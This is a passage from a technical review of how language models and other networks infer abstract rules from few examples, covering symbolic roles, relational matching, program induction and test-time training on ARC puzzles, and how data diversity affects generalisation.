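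Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, found a similar geometry in a task whose structure the model had to discover from feedback. Made-up words such as "baf" and "teq" each called for the answer "left" or "right", and occasionally all the correct answers reversed without warning. After a single mistake, a learner that understands the structure can reverse its answers to the other words too. The open models they tested, from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, did this in only 16.2% of sessions.

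In those sessions, the models represented the hidden state of the task (normal or reversed) more uniformly across words. Zeng and Wang trained a simple classifier to recognise the state from the model's representations of two of the words, then tested it on the other two. It was right 85% of the time in sessions with this kind of inference and 75% in sessions without it.

The researchers also tried to train models to infer. Fine-tuning on sequences from the task raised the share of sessions with inference to 76.1%. Training only to make the differences between states parallel, without predicting the sequences, also raised it, to 43.2%. This suggests that the geometry helps the models infer. But this second method required the researchers to group the training trials by hidden state, so some of the gain may come from that extra information.

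### Is this symbol processing?

In algebra or a computer program, a variable's symbol stays the same whatever its value, the system can look up the value, and the rules apply to the symbol regardless of the value. Llama3-70B can clearly look up the value of a role, but its roles only approximate the other two properties because traces of the particular words remain. Yang and colleagues accept this and say the model carries out an approximate version of their three stages. They suggest that the traces may explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others when the logical form is the same.

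Whether approximate roles qualify depends on what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a network does so only if its states can be mapped onto the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. The swap with the ABB prompt tests for this, and setting the role to B favours "music", as expected.

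The paper also lists three conditions for saying that part of a network represents something: the part must carry information about that thing, the network must use the information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing. The roles seem to meet all three. The similarity tests show that they carry the information, and the swaps show that the network uses it. The swaps also show that the roles can misrepresent a prompt, because after a swap the model treats an ABA prompt as ABB.

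Any such account faces a serious objection. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a proof by Sutter and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Finding a mapping would then prove nothing. Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that a mapping explains something only if it also predicts what the network will do in new cases, which contrived mappings are unlikely to do. They also allow that a simple algorithm with a few mismatches can explain a network better than a complicated algorithm that reproduces all the network's errors.

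The three-stage account does fairly well by this standard, because it uses parts the network really has and predicts an answer that is wrong in both prompts. But Yang and colleagues tested only two patterns, each three words long. Goodale and Mascarenhas faulted Lake and Baroni's network because it could repeat a colour eight times but not nine. A critic could fairly ask, likewise, whether these roles still work in longer patterns or in patterns with more variables than the model usually processes.

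Researchers also disagree about what this implies about people. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the computational level, which describes the problem a system solves, from the algorithmic level, which describes the steps and representations it uses to do so. People combine ideas systematically, produce new sentences and learn rules from few examples, and many researchers took this as evidence that human thought uses symbols at the algorithmic level. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that such behaviour no longer supports that conclusion, because neural networks now do much the same. The paper keeps symbols at the computational level, partly because these networks learned from language, code and mathematics, which are themselves symbolic systems.

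The argument is weaker if the networks succeed because they have learned to process symbols, since the old inference from behaviour to symbols would then be right about the networks too. Griffiths and colleagues, including Taylor Webb, who also worked on the Llama3-70B study, allow for this possibility by calling for a better understanding of how networks might implement symbolic systems. But they warn that the circuits researchers have found are often brittle. For example, a circuit that identifies who received a drink in "John gave a drink to …" fails when the sentence structure changes slightly.

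Yang and colleagues think each side of the older debate was partly right. In their view, networks do not need the built-in symbols Marcus argued for, but Fodor and Pylyshyn may have been right that abstract reasoning needs symbols of some kind. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (Boleda, 2025) takes a similar view of language models in general. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky et al., 2025) shows that a transformer can in principle run any symbolic program, but not that training would find one.

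Qin and colleagues make the strongest claim, that their models approximate a classical symbol-processing machine. Yet in one of their experiments, editing a small set of keys and values made models output that Alice's daughter was Beth but that Beth's mother was Daisy. A program that stored each relationship once and read it in both directions could not give both answers.

### When objects compete with relations

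Pictures give a model much more to go on besides the relation than ABA prompts made of random words do. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, a task that psychologists use with children and apes. The model sees two sample pictures that share a made-up name, each showing, for example, three shapes in the order small, large, small. It must then decide which of two further pictures the name also fits. The relational match has the same pattern with new shapes, while the object match reuses objects from the samples but breaks the pattern.

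The test measures a preference, since neither choice is strictly wrong. Young children tend to choose the object match, while adults tend to choose the relational one. Each model received 729 sets of pictures, with the two options in both orders.

| Model | Relational choices, answering directly | Relational choices, reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2% | 83.4% |
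| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 99.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 26.3% | 83.6% |
| InternVL3-38B | 100% | 98.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 28.9% | 51.7% |

The larger model in each family always chose the relational match, and the smaller one usually chose the object match unless it could reason first. But the larger models were less consistent on a harder relation, where the samples shared only the number of objects. GPT-5.4 chose the relational match 82.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 chose it 93% of the time.

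Small random changes to each object's colour and size also weakened the preference for relations, and the drop was steeper in smaller models. Under the strongest noise, Gemma 4 26B fell from about 100% to 92%, while the smaller Gemma 4 E4B fell from about 75% to 50%. InternVL3-38B fell by 8 or 9 points, and InternVL3-8B fell from about 25% to 10%.

The noise was meant to leave every object recognisable, but the strongest colour noise made some colours ambiguous. A test on Gemma 4 E4B avoided this problem by changing only the sizes and keeping every object within its category of small, medium or large. The share of relational choices still fell from 78% to 69%, possibly because two "small" circles were no longer exactly the same size and the model had to treat them as equal despite a visible difference. Minegishi and colleagues leave open whether the models compare the raw sizes or their categories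 become less reliable.

In the early layers of Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, the representations of the samples were closer to the object match than to the relational match. This reversed about 45% of the way through the 4B model and about 30% of the way through the 9B model. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, which chose between the two matches at chance level, the object match stayed closer throughout.

Minegishi and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible by swapping activations between trials in which the relational match was picture A and trials in which it was picture B. This design is weaker than the one Yang and colleagues used because the correct answer also changes between trials. A head that only carried the final choice of letter would look like a relational head, and the strongest one in Gemma 4 26B was indeed very near the output. But removing the top three relational heads also hurt performance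 on ARC puzzles more than removing three random heads did, and in those puzzles the model fills in a grid instead of picking a letter. So these heads probably do more than carry the choice of letter.

Without those three heads, Gemma 4 26B's direct answers fell from 100% relational to 50%, which is chance. When the model reasoned step by step, still without the heads, its answers were 100% relational across 60 judgements. Written reasoning must therefore identify the relation through another mechanism. Nobody has traced that mechanism yet, but in their reasoning the models describe the pattern in words, which may let them compare descriptions instead of pictures.

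## Inferring the rule at test time by writing programs or updating weights

A written rule has a practical advantage over one hidden in a network's activations: a computer can run it on the examples before anyone relies on it for the query. Program induction depends on this check. The learner searches for a program that turns each example's input into its output, then runs that program on the new case. This takes four things:

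- a language, which is a set of basic operations and ways to combine them
- a search, which produces candidate programs
- a check, which runs each candidate on every example
- a preference among the candidates that pass, usually for the shortest

The programming language fixes the hypothesis space, and the preference among programs acts as a prior. The main alternative to writing a program is test-time training, which updates a neural network's weights on the examples from the puzzle it has to solve.

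### One puzzle, two programs

Here is a small puzzle in the style of ARC. Each grid has two rows, separated by a slash.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | red, blue / red, blue | blue, red / blue, red |
| Second pair | green, yellow, grey / green, yellow, grey | grey, yellow, green / grey, yellow, green |
| Query | red, blue / green, yellow | ? |

Suppose the language has three operations: flip the grid left to right, flip it top to bottom, and turn it a quarter turn clockwise. There are 3 programs with one operation and 9 with two. A computer can run all 12 almost instantly, and four of them reproduce both outputs. One is the left-right flip. The other three produce a half-turn, either with two quarter turns or with the two flips in either order. The half-turn also fits because it is a left-right flip that swaps the top and bottom rows, which are identical in both examples.

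In the query they differ. The flip gives "blue, red / yellow, green" and the half-turn gives "yellow, green / blue, red".

A learner that picks the shortest program will choose the flip, while one that picks the most common answer among the four programs will choose the half-turn, by three to one. A Bayesian learner adds up the prior probabilities of all the programs that give each answer. Suppose its prior is the probability of generating a program by choosing each operation uniformly at random and tossing a coin after each one to decide whether to stop. The flip then has a prior of 1/6 and each two-operation program has 1/36, so the flip is twice as probable as the half-turn, at least among programs this short.

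As with "grue", the result depends on the vocabulary. If the basic operations were a half-turn and a top-bottom flip, the half-turn would take one operation and the left-right flip would take two. A third example with two different rows would rule out one of the two rules, whichever operations were basic.

Systems make this choice differently. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) got reference solutions for ARC puzzles by sampling five programs per puzzle from the language model Gemini Pro 3.1 and keeping the shortest correct one. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), the software ranks programs by how many examples they reproduce, then merges those that give the same answer to the query, so the three versions of the half-turn would count as one candidate.

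For real puzzles, finding any program that fits the examples is usually harder than choosing between two that do. A language with 100 operations has 100 million four-step programs and a trillion six-step programs.

### Tolerating a misfit

If one cell in an example's output is wrong, a check that requires an exact match rejects the true program. As with wrong labels, the remedy is to weigh each program's mismatches against its length.

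Suppose each output cell has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a wrong cell is equally likely to have any of the other nine colours. The examples are then 891 times less probable under a program that misses one cell than under a program that gets every cell right. If the language has 100 operations, each extra operation makes a program about 100 times less probable before any examples are seen. After seeing the examples, a program that reproduces the missed cell with one extra operation is therefore about 9 times more probable than the simpler program, while a program that needs two extra operations is about 11 times less probable.

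This calculation assumes that cells go wrong independently, so it penalises the true program far too heavily if a teacher pasted in the output of a different puzzle. To handle such errors, a learner needs a separate probability that a whole example is wrong. Ranking programs by how many examples they reproduce has a similar effect, since getting one cell of an example wrong counts the same as getting most of it wrong.

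### Logic rules and pen strokes

In inductive logic programming, a field Stephen Muggleton named in 1991, a learner searches for logical rules using positive and negative examples and background facts. From facts about who is whose parent and a few examples of grandparents, it might learn "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y". Because X, Y and Z are variables, the rule also applies to families that weren't in the examples.

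Muggleton's 1995 program Progol could tolerate noise. It raised a rule's score for each positive example the rule covered and lowered it for each negative one and for the rule's length. But somebody had to supply the relation "parent" in advance, just as Winston had to supply "supports" and "touches", and the search grew quickly with rule length.

Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum applied the same approach to handwriting in Bayesian Program Learning, published in *Science* in 2015. Their system represents a character as a program that sets the number of pen strokes, builds each stroke from smaller movements, and specifies where it joins earlier strokes, for example at the end or partway along. The system learned which strokes and joins are common from recordings of people's pen movements as they drew characters from 30 alphabets.

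To compare two drawings, the system finds programs that could have produced the first and estimates how probable the second would be if the same program had drawn it with slightly different movements. The method therefore allows for differences between drawings of the same character, since no two people draw a character identically. In the original one-shot Omniglot task, the system made errors on 3.3% of trials, compared with 4.5% for people. It also drew new versions of characters, and judges who tried to tell its drawings from people's were right 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, its programs are built from pen strokes, so they are no use for learning about anything but drawings.

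### Language models that write, run and revise

The original ARC puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with the same format but harder puzzles that often combine several rules. The organisers score contest entries on private puzzles and test commercial models on a separate, unpublished set that they call semi-private.

According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), ARC solvers from 2020 to 2022 mostly tried every program up to some length. Neural networks were first introduced to guide this search. Together, the teams in the 2020 contest solved 49% of the private puzzles with variants of brute-force search. ARC Prize (2024), the organisation that now runs the contest, took this as a sign that many of the puzzles reveal little about general intelligence.

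A language model trained on code can write a plausible Python program for a puzzle, so the search no longer has to start with the shortest programs and work upwards. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) recounts that in 2024 Ryan Greenblatt sampled many Python programs per puzzle from GPT-4o and kept those that reproduced the examples. This solved 42% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, whereas GPT-4o solved 9% with one attempt at answering directly.

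Newer systems also revise their programs, using a loop like the one that raised GPT-4o's scores on noisy list functions. The model rewrites programs that fail on the examples until one fits them all or the budget runs out. The system then runs the best program on the query.

Some versions evolve many programs instead of revising one at a time. The AI company Imbue (2026) kept a population of Python programs for each puzzle. It repeatedly picked a parent, with better programs more likely to be picked, and added altered copies of it to the population.

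*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls such procedures refinement loops and describes them as the main theme of 2025. A loop built by the company Poetiq raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% without changing the model's weights. The cost per puzzle rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31.

These loops often have no explicit preference for short programs. Their prior is largely the model's tendency to write the kinds of code that people write. Researchers can also ask the model to simplify its program as it goes. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that this may provide a useful bias towards simplicity, but that repeated rewriting can also break a program that was partly right.

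A grid has so many possible outputs that a program unrelated to the rule would almost never fit all the examples by luck. Most wrong programs that do fit closely resemble the correct one, as the half-turn resembles the flip. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that about 9% of the sampled programs that fitted all of a puzzle's examples gave the wrong answer to the query. A majority vote would have removed about half of these, because they came from puzzles where most of the fitting programs were right.

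### The "No Silver Bullets" system

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the strongest systems of this kind, an entry in the 2026 ARC contest. Several agents, each a copy of a language model that can write files and run code, work on the same puzzle in separate workspaces. Each writes and tests transformation programs. Another agent, the refiner, then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate outputs.

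Separate workspaces should keep one agent's early mistake from spreading to the others. The refiner can then compare several attempts instead of improving only one. The method is not pure program induction, because the refiner revises output grids and its final answer may differ from what every program produced.

The contest didn't allow calls to a commercial model over the internet, so Frieder used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights. It had to fit onto four modest L4 graphics processors along with all the agents' sessions. The model consists partly of "experts", sub-networks that handle different inputs. Frieder removed some of the experts, stored each weight of the others in three bits, and trained the compressed model to imitate the original. A separate small model sped up the writing by drafting the next few tokens for the large one to check.

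The system scored 87.22 out of 100 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 within a twelve-hour limit, which allows an average of three minutes for each of the contest's 240 hidden puzzles. One of the two entries that Frieder selected for final scoring also used weights from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The system loaded those weights at the start, so they do not depend on the particular puzzle.

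Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices, and the underlying models had also improved, so writing and testing programs should not get all the credit. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* cites a score of 42.4% on the semi-private puzzles for Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model with a similar name, at its highest reasoning setting and without the contest's time limit. At the low setting it scored 22.8%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles in the final results of December 2026.

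### Program search without a neural network

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a program-search system with no neural network. AlexNot looks for the programs that best compress a puzzle, balancing each program's complexity against its errors. An evolutionary search generates the programs, and hand-written pattern-matchers for basic ideas about objects and space guide it towards promising ones. The system returns a set of weighted answers instead of a single best program.

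AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle took about 30 processor-seconds and cost $0.000035. The winner of the 2025 contest cost about $0.20 per puzzle, over 5,000 times as much.

The two systems faced different puzzles, so 13.33% and Frieder's 87.22 are only roughly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that knowing which programs are worth trying matters a great deal. A language model learns this from training on code and text, while in AlexNot it had to be written in by hand. The AlexNot paper presents the system as a proof of concept and does not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

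AlexNot's answers were still useful to a neural system. When Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, the neural network that won in 2025, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC had scored 24.03% the year before, but on a different, private set of puzzles. The same team adapted AlexNot to recover differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements, which no program should be expected to fit exactly at every point.

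### Test-time training, step by step

NVARC relied on test-time training. The method resembles the inner loop of MAML, which takes a few training steps on a task's shots, but it first turns those shots into many small puzzles. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, used this procedure:

1. Before the test, fine-tune a language model on artificial grid puzzles. Their main model was Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion weights.
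2. When a new puzzle arrives, leave out one of its example pairs. If there are three pairs, the first two can serve as examples and the third as a query with a known answer. Each pair takes a turn as the query.
3. Make more small puzzles by reordering the examples, flipping or rotating the grids, and exchanging the colours. Every grid in a small puzzle gets the same change, so the puzzle still has one consistent rule.
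4. Train on these small puzzles. Only an adapter changes, which is a small set of extra weights attached to the model, and each real puzzle gets its own.
5. Show the adapted model several flipped or rotated versions of the real puzzle, and undo the change in each of its answers.
6. Take a vote in two rounds. The three most common answers from each kind of transformation go into a final vote, and the top two become the submission, since ARC allows two attempts. The next puzzle starts again from the original weights.

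Three pairs give three small puzzles, or six if each also appears with its examples in the other order. The eight combinations of rotations and flips turn six into 48, and swapping colours gives even more. Akyürek and colleagues used at most 250 of these small puzzles for each original puzzle.

Exchanging the colours, like replacing the letters in a template, changes the cells but not the relations between them, so training favours rules that depend on those relations. But the procedure adds no new information about the rule. In the flip puzzle, both the flip and the half-turn (each transformed along with the grids) fit every small puzzle that step 3 could produce, so the network's answer would still depend on its existing bias.

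On the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the whole procedure raised the score of the 8-billion-weight model from 18.3% to 47.1%. The team then removed parts of the procedure one at a time from a smaller model and tested it on 80 puzzles. Without flips, rotations and colour changes, the model solved 55% fewer puzzles than with the full method. It solved 38% fewer when trained on the pairs one by one, instead of as small puzzles with examples and a query. Sharing one adapter among all the puzzles reduced the number solved by 24%, possibly because different puzzles needed conflicting changes to the same weights.

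Part of the rise from 18.3% to 47.1% comes from predicting under several transformations and voting, which requires no training. Li and colleagues separated the two effects in their own system, BARC, by comparing test-time training with reranking, which chooses the answer that the model assigns the highest probability across several transformed versions of the puzzle.

| BARC's direct predictions on ARC-AGI-1 | Without reranking | With reranking |
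|---|---|---|
| Without test-time training | 29.1% | 35.3% |
| With test-time training | 39.3% | 43.0% |

Updating the weights added about ten points on its own and about eight when reranking was already in use. So the training helps, but some of the gain usually reported for it comes from looking at the same puzzle in several ways.

Akyürek and colleagues also tried the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied text tasks, with ten examples of each. Although these tasks have no grids to rotate or colours to swap, average accuracy rose from 50.5% with in-context learning alone to 57.8%. The largest gain came on completing sequences of brackets, a task with a strict structural rule. Accuracy on evaluating true-or-false expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. The researchers suggest that the method helps less when a task needs step-by-step calculation, but they leave open why some tasks gain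 more than others.

### Test-time training in the ARC contests

During the 2024 contest, the best score on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5%. The two highest-scoring teams, MindsAI (55.5%) and the ARChitects (53.5%), both used test-time training. The ARChitects won because MindsAI did not publish its code.

The 2025 contest used the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. NVARC won with 24.03%, followed by the ARChitects with 16.53% and MindsAI with 12.64%. Chollet and colleagues credit test-time training for the winning scores in both years, but these scores measure complete systems, not test-time training alone. ARC Prize (2025) describes NVARC as combining an improved version of the ARChitects' test-time-trained model with parts of a different, much smaller network. NVIDIA, whose team built NVARC, also stresses the artificial puzzles the team prepared in advance. Slow reasoning methods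 did not fit within the contest's time limit, so the team used them beforehand to produce training data.

The experiments by Akyürek and colleagues and by Li and colleagues are therefore better evidence of what weight updates contribute, though the public puzzles may have been in the models' pretraining data. When Akyürek and colleagues combined their method with BARC's programs, the joint system solved about 62% of the public puzzles, close to the human average of 60.2%, but only 47.5% of the semi-private ones. The team thought a difference between the two sets of puzzles might explain the drop.

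### When a program beats a predicted answer

Li and colleagues designed BARC to compare the two approaches fairly. They trained two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same artificial puzzles. One learned to write a Python program for each puzzle, and the other learned to predict the output grid directly. Their overall scores were similar, but each version missed most of the puzzles that the other solved. Retrained copies of each version tended to solve the same puzzles as before, so the difference was not just due to luck in training.

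Programs did better at counting, exact calculation and combining several operations. A program that can count to three can usually count to thirty, and one function's output can be the next one's input. Direct prediction did better on perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. People do this easily, but a programmer has to find a precise definition that covers every irregular shape.

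Li and colleagues' models and the people who attempted the same puzzles found different ones difficult. All the models did better than the human average on the fifth of the puzzles that people found hardest, and worse on the fifth that people found easiest. Some rules are evidently short in Python but hard for people to notice, and others are obvious to people but awkward to write in code.

Writing programs also takes a larger search than predicting the answer directly. With 20,000 sampled programs per puzzle, BARC's program writer solved 38% of the public puzzles. With only a few hundred samples, it solved 14%, while a low-compute version of direct prediction solved about 32%. On the contest's private puzzles, these two smaller versions scored 4% and 18%, respectively.

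One advantage of programs is that a failed search can be detected, because no program reproduces the examples. A direct predictor always produces a grid and has no equivalent test. BARC therefore tried programs first and used direct prediction only when none of them fitted. This combination solved 56.75% of the public puzzles, compared with 38% for programs alone and 43% for the best direct predictor. The technical report *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) found the same pattern among that year's contest entries, where the best systems of either kind scored around 40% alone and all the top scores came from combinations.

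Test-time training narrows the difference. BARC's direct predictor solved 42.2% of the puzzles that its program writer could solve, and 73.5% after Akyürek and colleagues applied their procedure. Weight updates can thus replace much of what the programs contributed, though in 2024 they could not replace all of it.

Moving away from code at first seemed to suit ARC-AGI-2. Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, had evolved Python programs for ARC-AGI-1 but found that many of ARC-AGI-2's rules became long and brittle in Python. He switched to rules in plain English, which a language model can apply with some judgement. However, a computer cannot run an English rule, so a failed check may mean that the rule is wrong or that the model misapplied it. When Berman wrote, the best language models scored only 16% on ARC-AGI-2. Frieder's agents later wrote programs for the same kind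 of puzzle and did far better, so Berman's difficulty probably came more from the models of the time than from Python.

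## Why learning from few examples rests on large and varied training data

Berman's models and Frieder's agents were given the same kind of puzzle, with only a few example pairs per puzzle. The examples were no more informative in 2026 than before, but the models had learned far more before they were tested on them.

Llama3-70B can pick up the pattern ABA from two complete examples, but Meta had already trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. If ABA and ABB were the only candidate patterns, one noise-free example would be enough to choose between them. The model acquired the candidates from that training, along with some way of applying a pattern to words that have not appeared in that pattern before.

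In Bayesian terms, pretraining builds the hypothesis space and the prior, and the prompt supplies the likelihood. Similarly, a player of the number game can infer "powers of two" from four numbers only if they already know what a power is.

Researchers can most easily study how much data such a prior requires by training networks from random weights, because they then control the entire training set.

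### A bound with two terms

Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a transformer can learn any template task whose labels are numbers, provided that no string matches two templates. After training on *n* strings, its error on any string *x* that matches a template *z* satisfies

|*f̂*(*x*) − *f*\*(*z*)| ≤ *C*√(log(1/δ)/*n*) + *C*√(1/ρ)

with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−*cn*). This holds even if *x* consists entirely of symbols that never occurred in training. The constants *C* and *c* depend on the templates and the network, but not on *n* or ρ.

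The first term comes from noise in the labels, which averages out as the number of strings grows. The second depends on ρ, the diversity of the data. Each symbol has some probability of replacing one of the wildcards, and ρ is one divided by the largest of these probabilities. In the same/different task with *m* equally common symbols, each symbol has a 2/*m* chance of replacing α or β, so ρ = *m*/2.

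| Training strings | Symbols | ρ | First term, divided by *C* (δ = 0.05) | Second term, divided by *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A and B | 1 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | A and B | 1 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 100 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Adding more copies of AA, BB, AB and BA shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second. Reducing the second term to a tenth of its size requires a hundred times as many symbols.

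An upper limit on the error does not prove that a learner with little variety in its training data must fail. A and B fail because repeating the same four strings cannot rule out "samish", a rule that reverses its meaning for every other letter and fits a million copies of the strings as well as it fits one. The bound also doesn't show how many symbols a real network needs, since that depends on *C*.

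The idea of the proof is that varied symbols make strings with the same template interchangeable:

1. Every layer except the last keeps its random starting weights. If the network is very wide, its trained output depends only on *K*(*x*, *x*′), which measures how similar two strings look after passing through those layers.
2. With varied symbols, almost any two training strings have no symbol in common. Their similarity then depends only on their templates, so *K*(AA, BB) equals *K*(QQ, RR), and *K*(AA, BC) equals *K*(QQ, RS).
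3. Each "same" string therefore has nearly the same list of similarities to the rest of the training set. CC has this list too, although C is new.
4. The trained network gives nearly equal outputs to strings with nearly equal lists. Its output for CC is roughly the average label of the "same" strings, which is +1.

With only the letters A and B, step 2 fails because AA shares a letter with AB and BA, so the similarities reflect the shared letters. Step 4 also requires the two templates to produce different lists. They do in a transformer because attention compares positions within a string, and this comparison gives the same result for AA as for CC.

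Training only the last layer is a simplification that also worked in an experiment, but it took more examples and more passes through them than training all the weights. In these experiments, *n* training strings used an alphabet of *n* symbols, so the number and variety of strings grew together. The results therefore cannot show how much each term matters in practice.

### Where plain networks fail

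A fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), has no attention. Each number in one layer simply feeds into every number in the next. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that the classical version cannot learn template tasks for unseen symbols, however many strings it trains on. For the same/different task, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The network has a separate input for each symbol in each position. "C in first place" and "D in first place" therefore have their own starting weights, both random.
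2. No training string contains C or D. Swapping the starting weights of those two inputs would give an equally likely starting network, and training would go exactly as before.
3. After the swap, though, the network gives CC the output it would otherwise have given DC.
4. Across random starts, then, CC and DC get the same range of outputs with the same probabilities. The network can't reliably answer +1 to one and −1 to the other.

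Transformers have their own difficulty when the answer is a symbol. The simplest such task is copying, where the training pairs are A to A, B to B and C to C, and the query is D. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that the longer the list of numbers a transformer uses to represent each symbol, the less the start of training reduces its error on D. This happens because training adjusts the weights along the directions that represent A, B and C, and in many dimensions the direction for D is almost at right angles to all of them. The proof covers only the start of training in a network with a single attention layer, but in their experiments larger models also copied unseen symbols less well.

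A small change to the attention heads remedies both problems. An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying their lists of numbers with a matrix of trained weights. Boix-Adserà and colleagues added *a***I** to that matrix, where **I** is the identity matrix and *a* is one trainable number. This raises the score of any two positions that hold the same symbol, even if the symbol never occurred in training. On several template tasks, it cut the data needed by about a factor of ten. They also added *b***I**, where *b* is a second trainable number, to the matrix that determines what a head passes on, which makes copying easy.

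They also added both numbers to each of the 144 heads of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and trained it from scratch on Wikipedia text. The 288 extra weights, in a model of 117 million, lowered perplexity from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small text collection and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one. The gain was smaller on the larger collection, as expected if the two numbers substitute for something the model can learn from data. Some heads in the ordinary pretrained GPT-2 had already learned a similar bonus for matching symbols, which may be why it learned to tell αβα from αββ better than a copy with random weights did.

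### Four ways to vary the data

Li and Webb varied each kind of diversity separately in their ABA and ABB prompts. Most of their networks used the smallest GPT-2 design, with around 90 million weights. They measured the flip rate, which is high when a network relies on roles that don't depend on the particular words.

| What varied | Low-diversity setting | Flip rate | High-diversity setting | Flip rate |
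|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct training prompts (vocabulary of 10,000) | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words or more | Close to 100% |
| Rules (vocabulary of 100) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Words that always have the same role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |

The vocabulary result is the most informative because the number of training prompts stayed at two million. Each word appeared in about 160,000 prompts when the vocabulary had 50 words, but in only about 800 when it had 10,000. Models that saw each word less often learned a more abstract solution, as the second term of the bound would suggest.

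In the first row, the networks trained on 200 prompts fitted their training data but failed on new prompts, so the flip rate only confirms that they had not learned the task. Also, 200 prompts can contain at most 800 of the 10,000 words, so nearly every test prompt would have included a word that never appeared in training, which is a different problem from a lack of variety.

The two sets of rules also differed in length. The two rules were three words long, while the ten, such as ABCBA and AABAB, were five words long. The longer patterns may have made it harder to succeed without roles, regardless of how many rules there were.

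The last row shows a shortcut. Suppose that during training "lamp" and "cloud" only ever have role A, and "river" and "fork" only ever have role B. In "lamp river river, cloud fork", a network can learn that "river" is a B word and complete the pattern with the other B word, "fork", without detecting that "river" occurred twice. Networks trained this way scored near the maximum on ordinary test prompts. When Li and Webb reversed the roles at test time, networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed, but those with a much larger vocabulary still did well. The roles of 100 words are easy to memorise, but with thousands of words, comparing them may be easier to learn.

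All these flip rates were measured when a network first reached 95% accuracy. When the small-vocabulary networks were trained far beyond that point, their flip rates eventually rose sharply. A twelve-layer network with a 50-word vocabulary needed about 6.5 times as many steps to develop roles as to become accurate. This resembles grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and begins to generalise much later, except that these networks were already accurate on new prompts.

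A two-layer network with only half a million weights took longer to become accurate, but by then its flip rate was already 96%. Li and Webb think it was too small to hold the statistical solution. Diversity therefore determines how soon roles appear, but in a small network they can appear without very diverse data.

A second task gave similar results. In "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the correct next word is "tall", so the network has to connect each name with the word after it. The flip rate fell from 100% to 44% when each word could be used only as a name or only as a description. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five words and at or near the maximum with all larger vocabularies.

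### Familiar words and unseen ones

Li and Webb also trained an MLP, which reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs but took about twice as many steps as the transformer to become accurate. They conclude that data diversity, not architecture, mainly drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms. This seems at first to contradict the proof that MLPs fail.

The two results come from different tests. Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested on symbols that did not appear in the training set, while Li and Webb drew training and test prompts from the same vocabulary. In Li and Webb's MLP experiment, the training set had five million prompts and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so each word appeared in about 2,000 prompts, and the test prompts combined these words in new ways.

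Li and Webb's MLP also benefited from looking up each word in a shared table of trained numbers, which gave a word the same representation in every position. The proof excludes this, because the swap in step 2 needs separate inputs for "C in first place" and "C in second place". Geiger and colleagues had likewise found that networks could extend equality to new objects when the objects were represented as patterns over shared inputs. Li and Webb did not test whether their MLP could handle words it had never trained on.

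Their conclusion therefore holds for familiar symbols in new roles, which is the usual situation for a large language model. Architecture still matters a great deal for new symbols, since adding one extra parameter per attention head helped as much as ten times the data.

### What varied pretraining teaches

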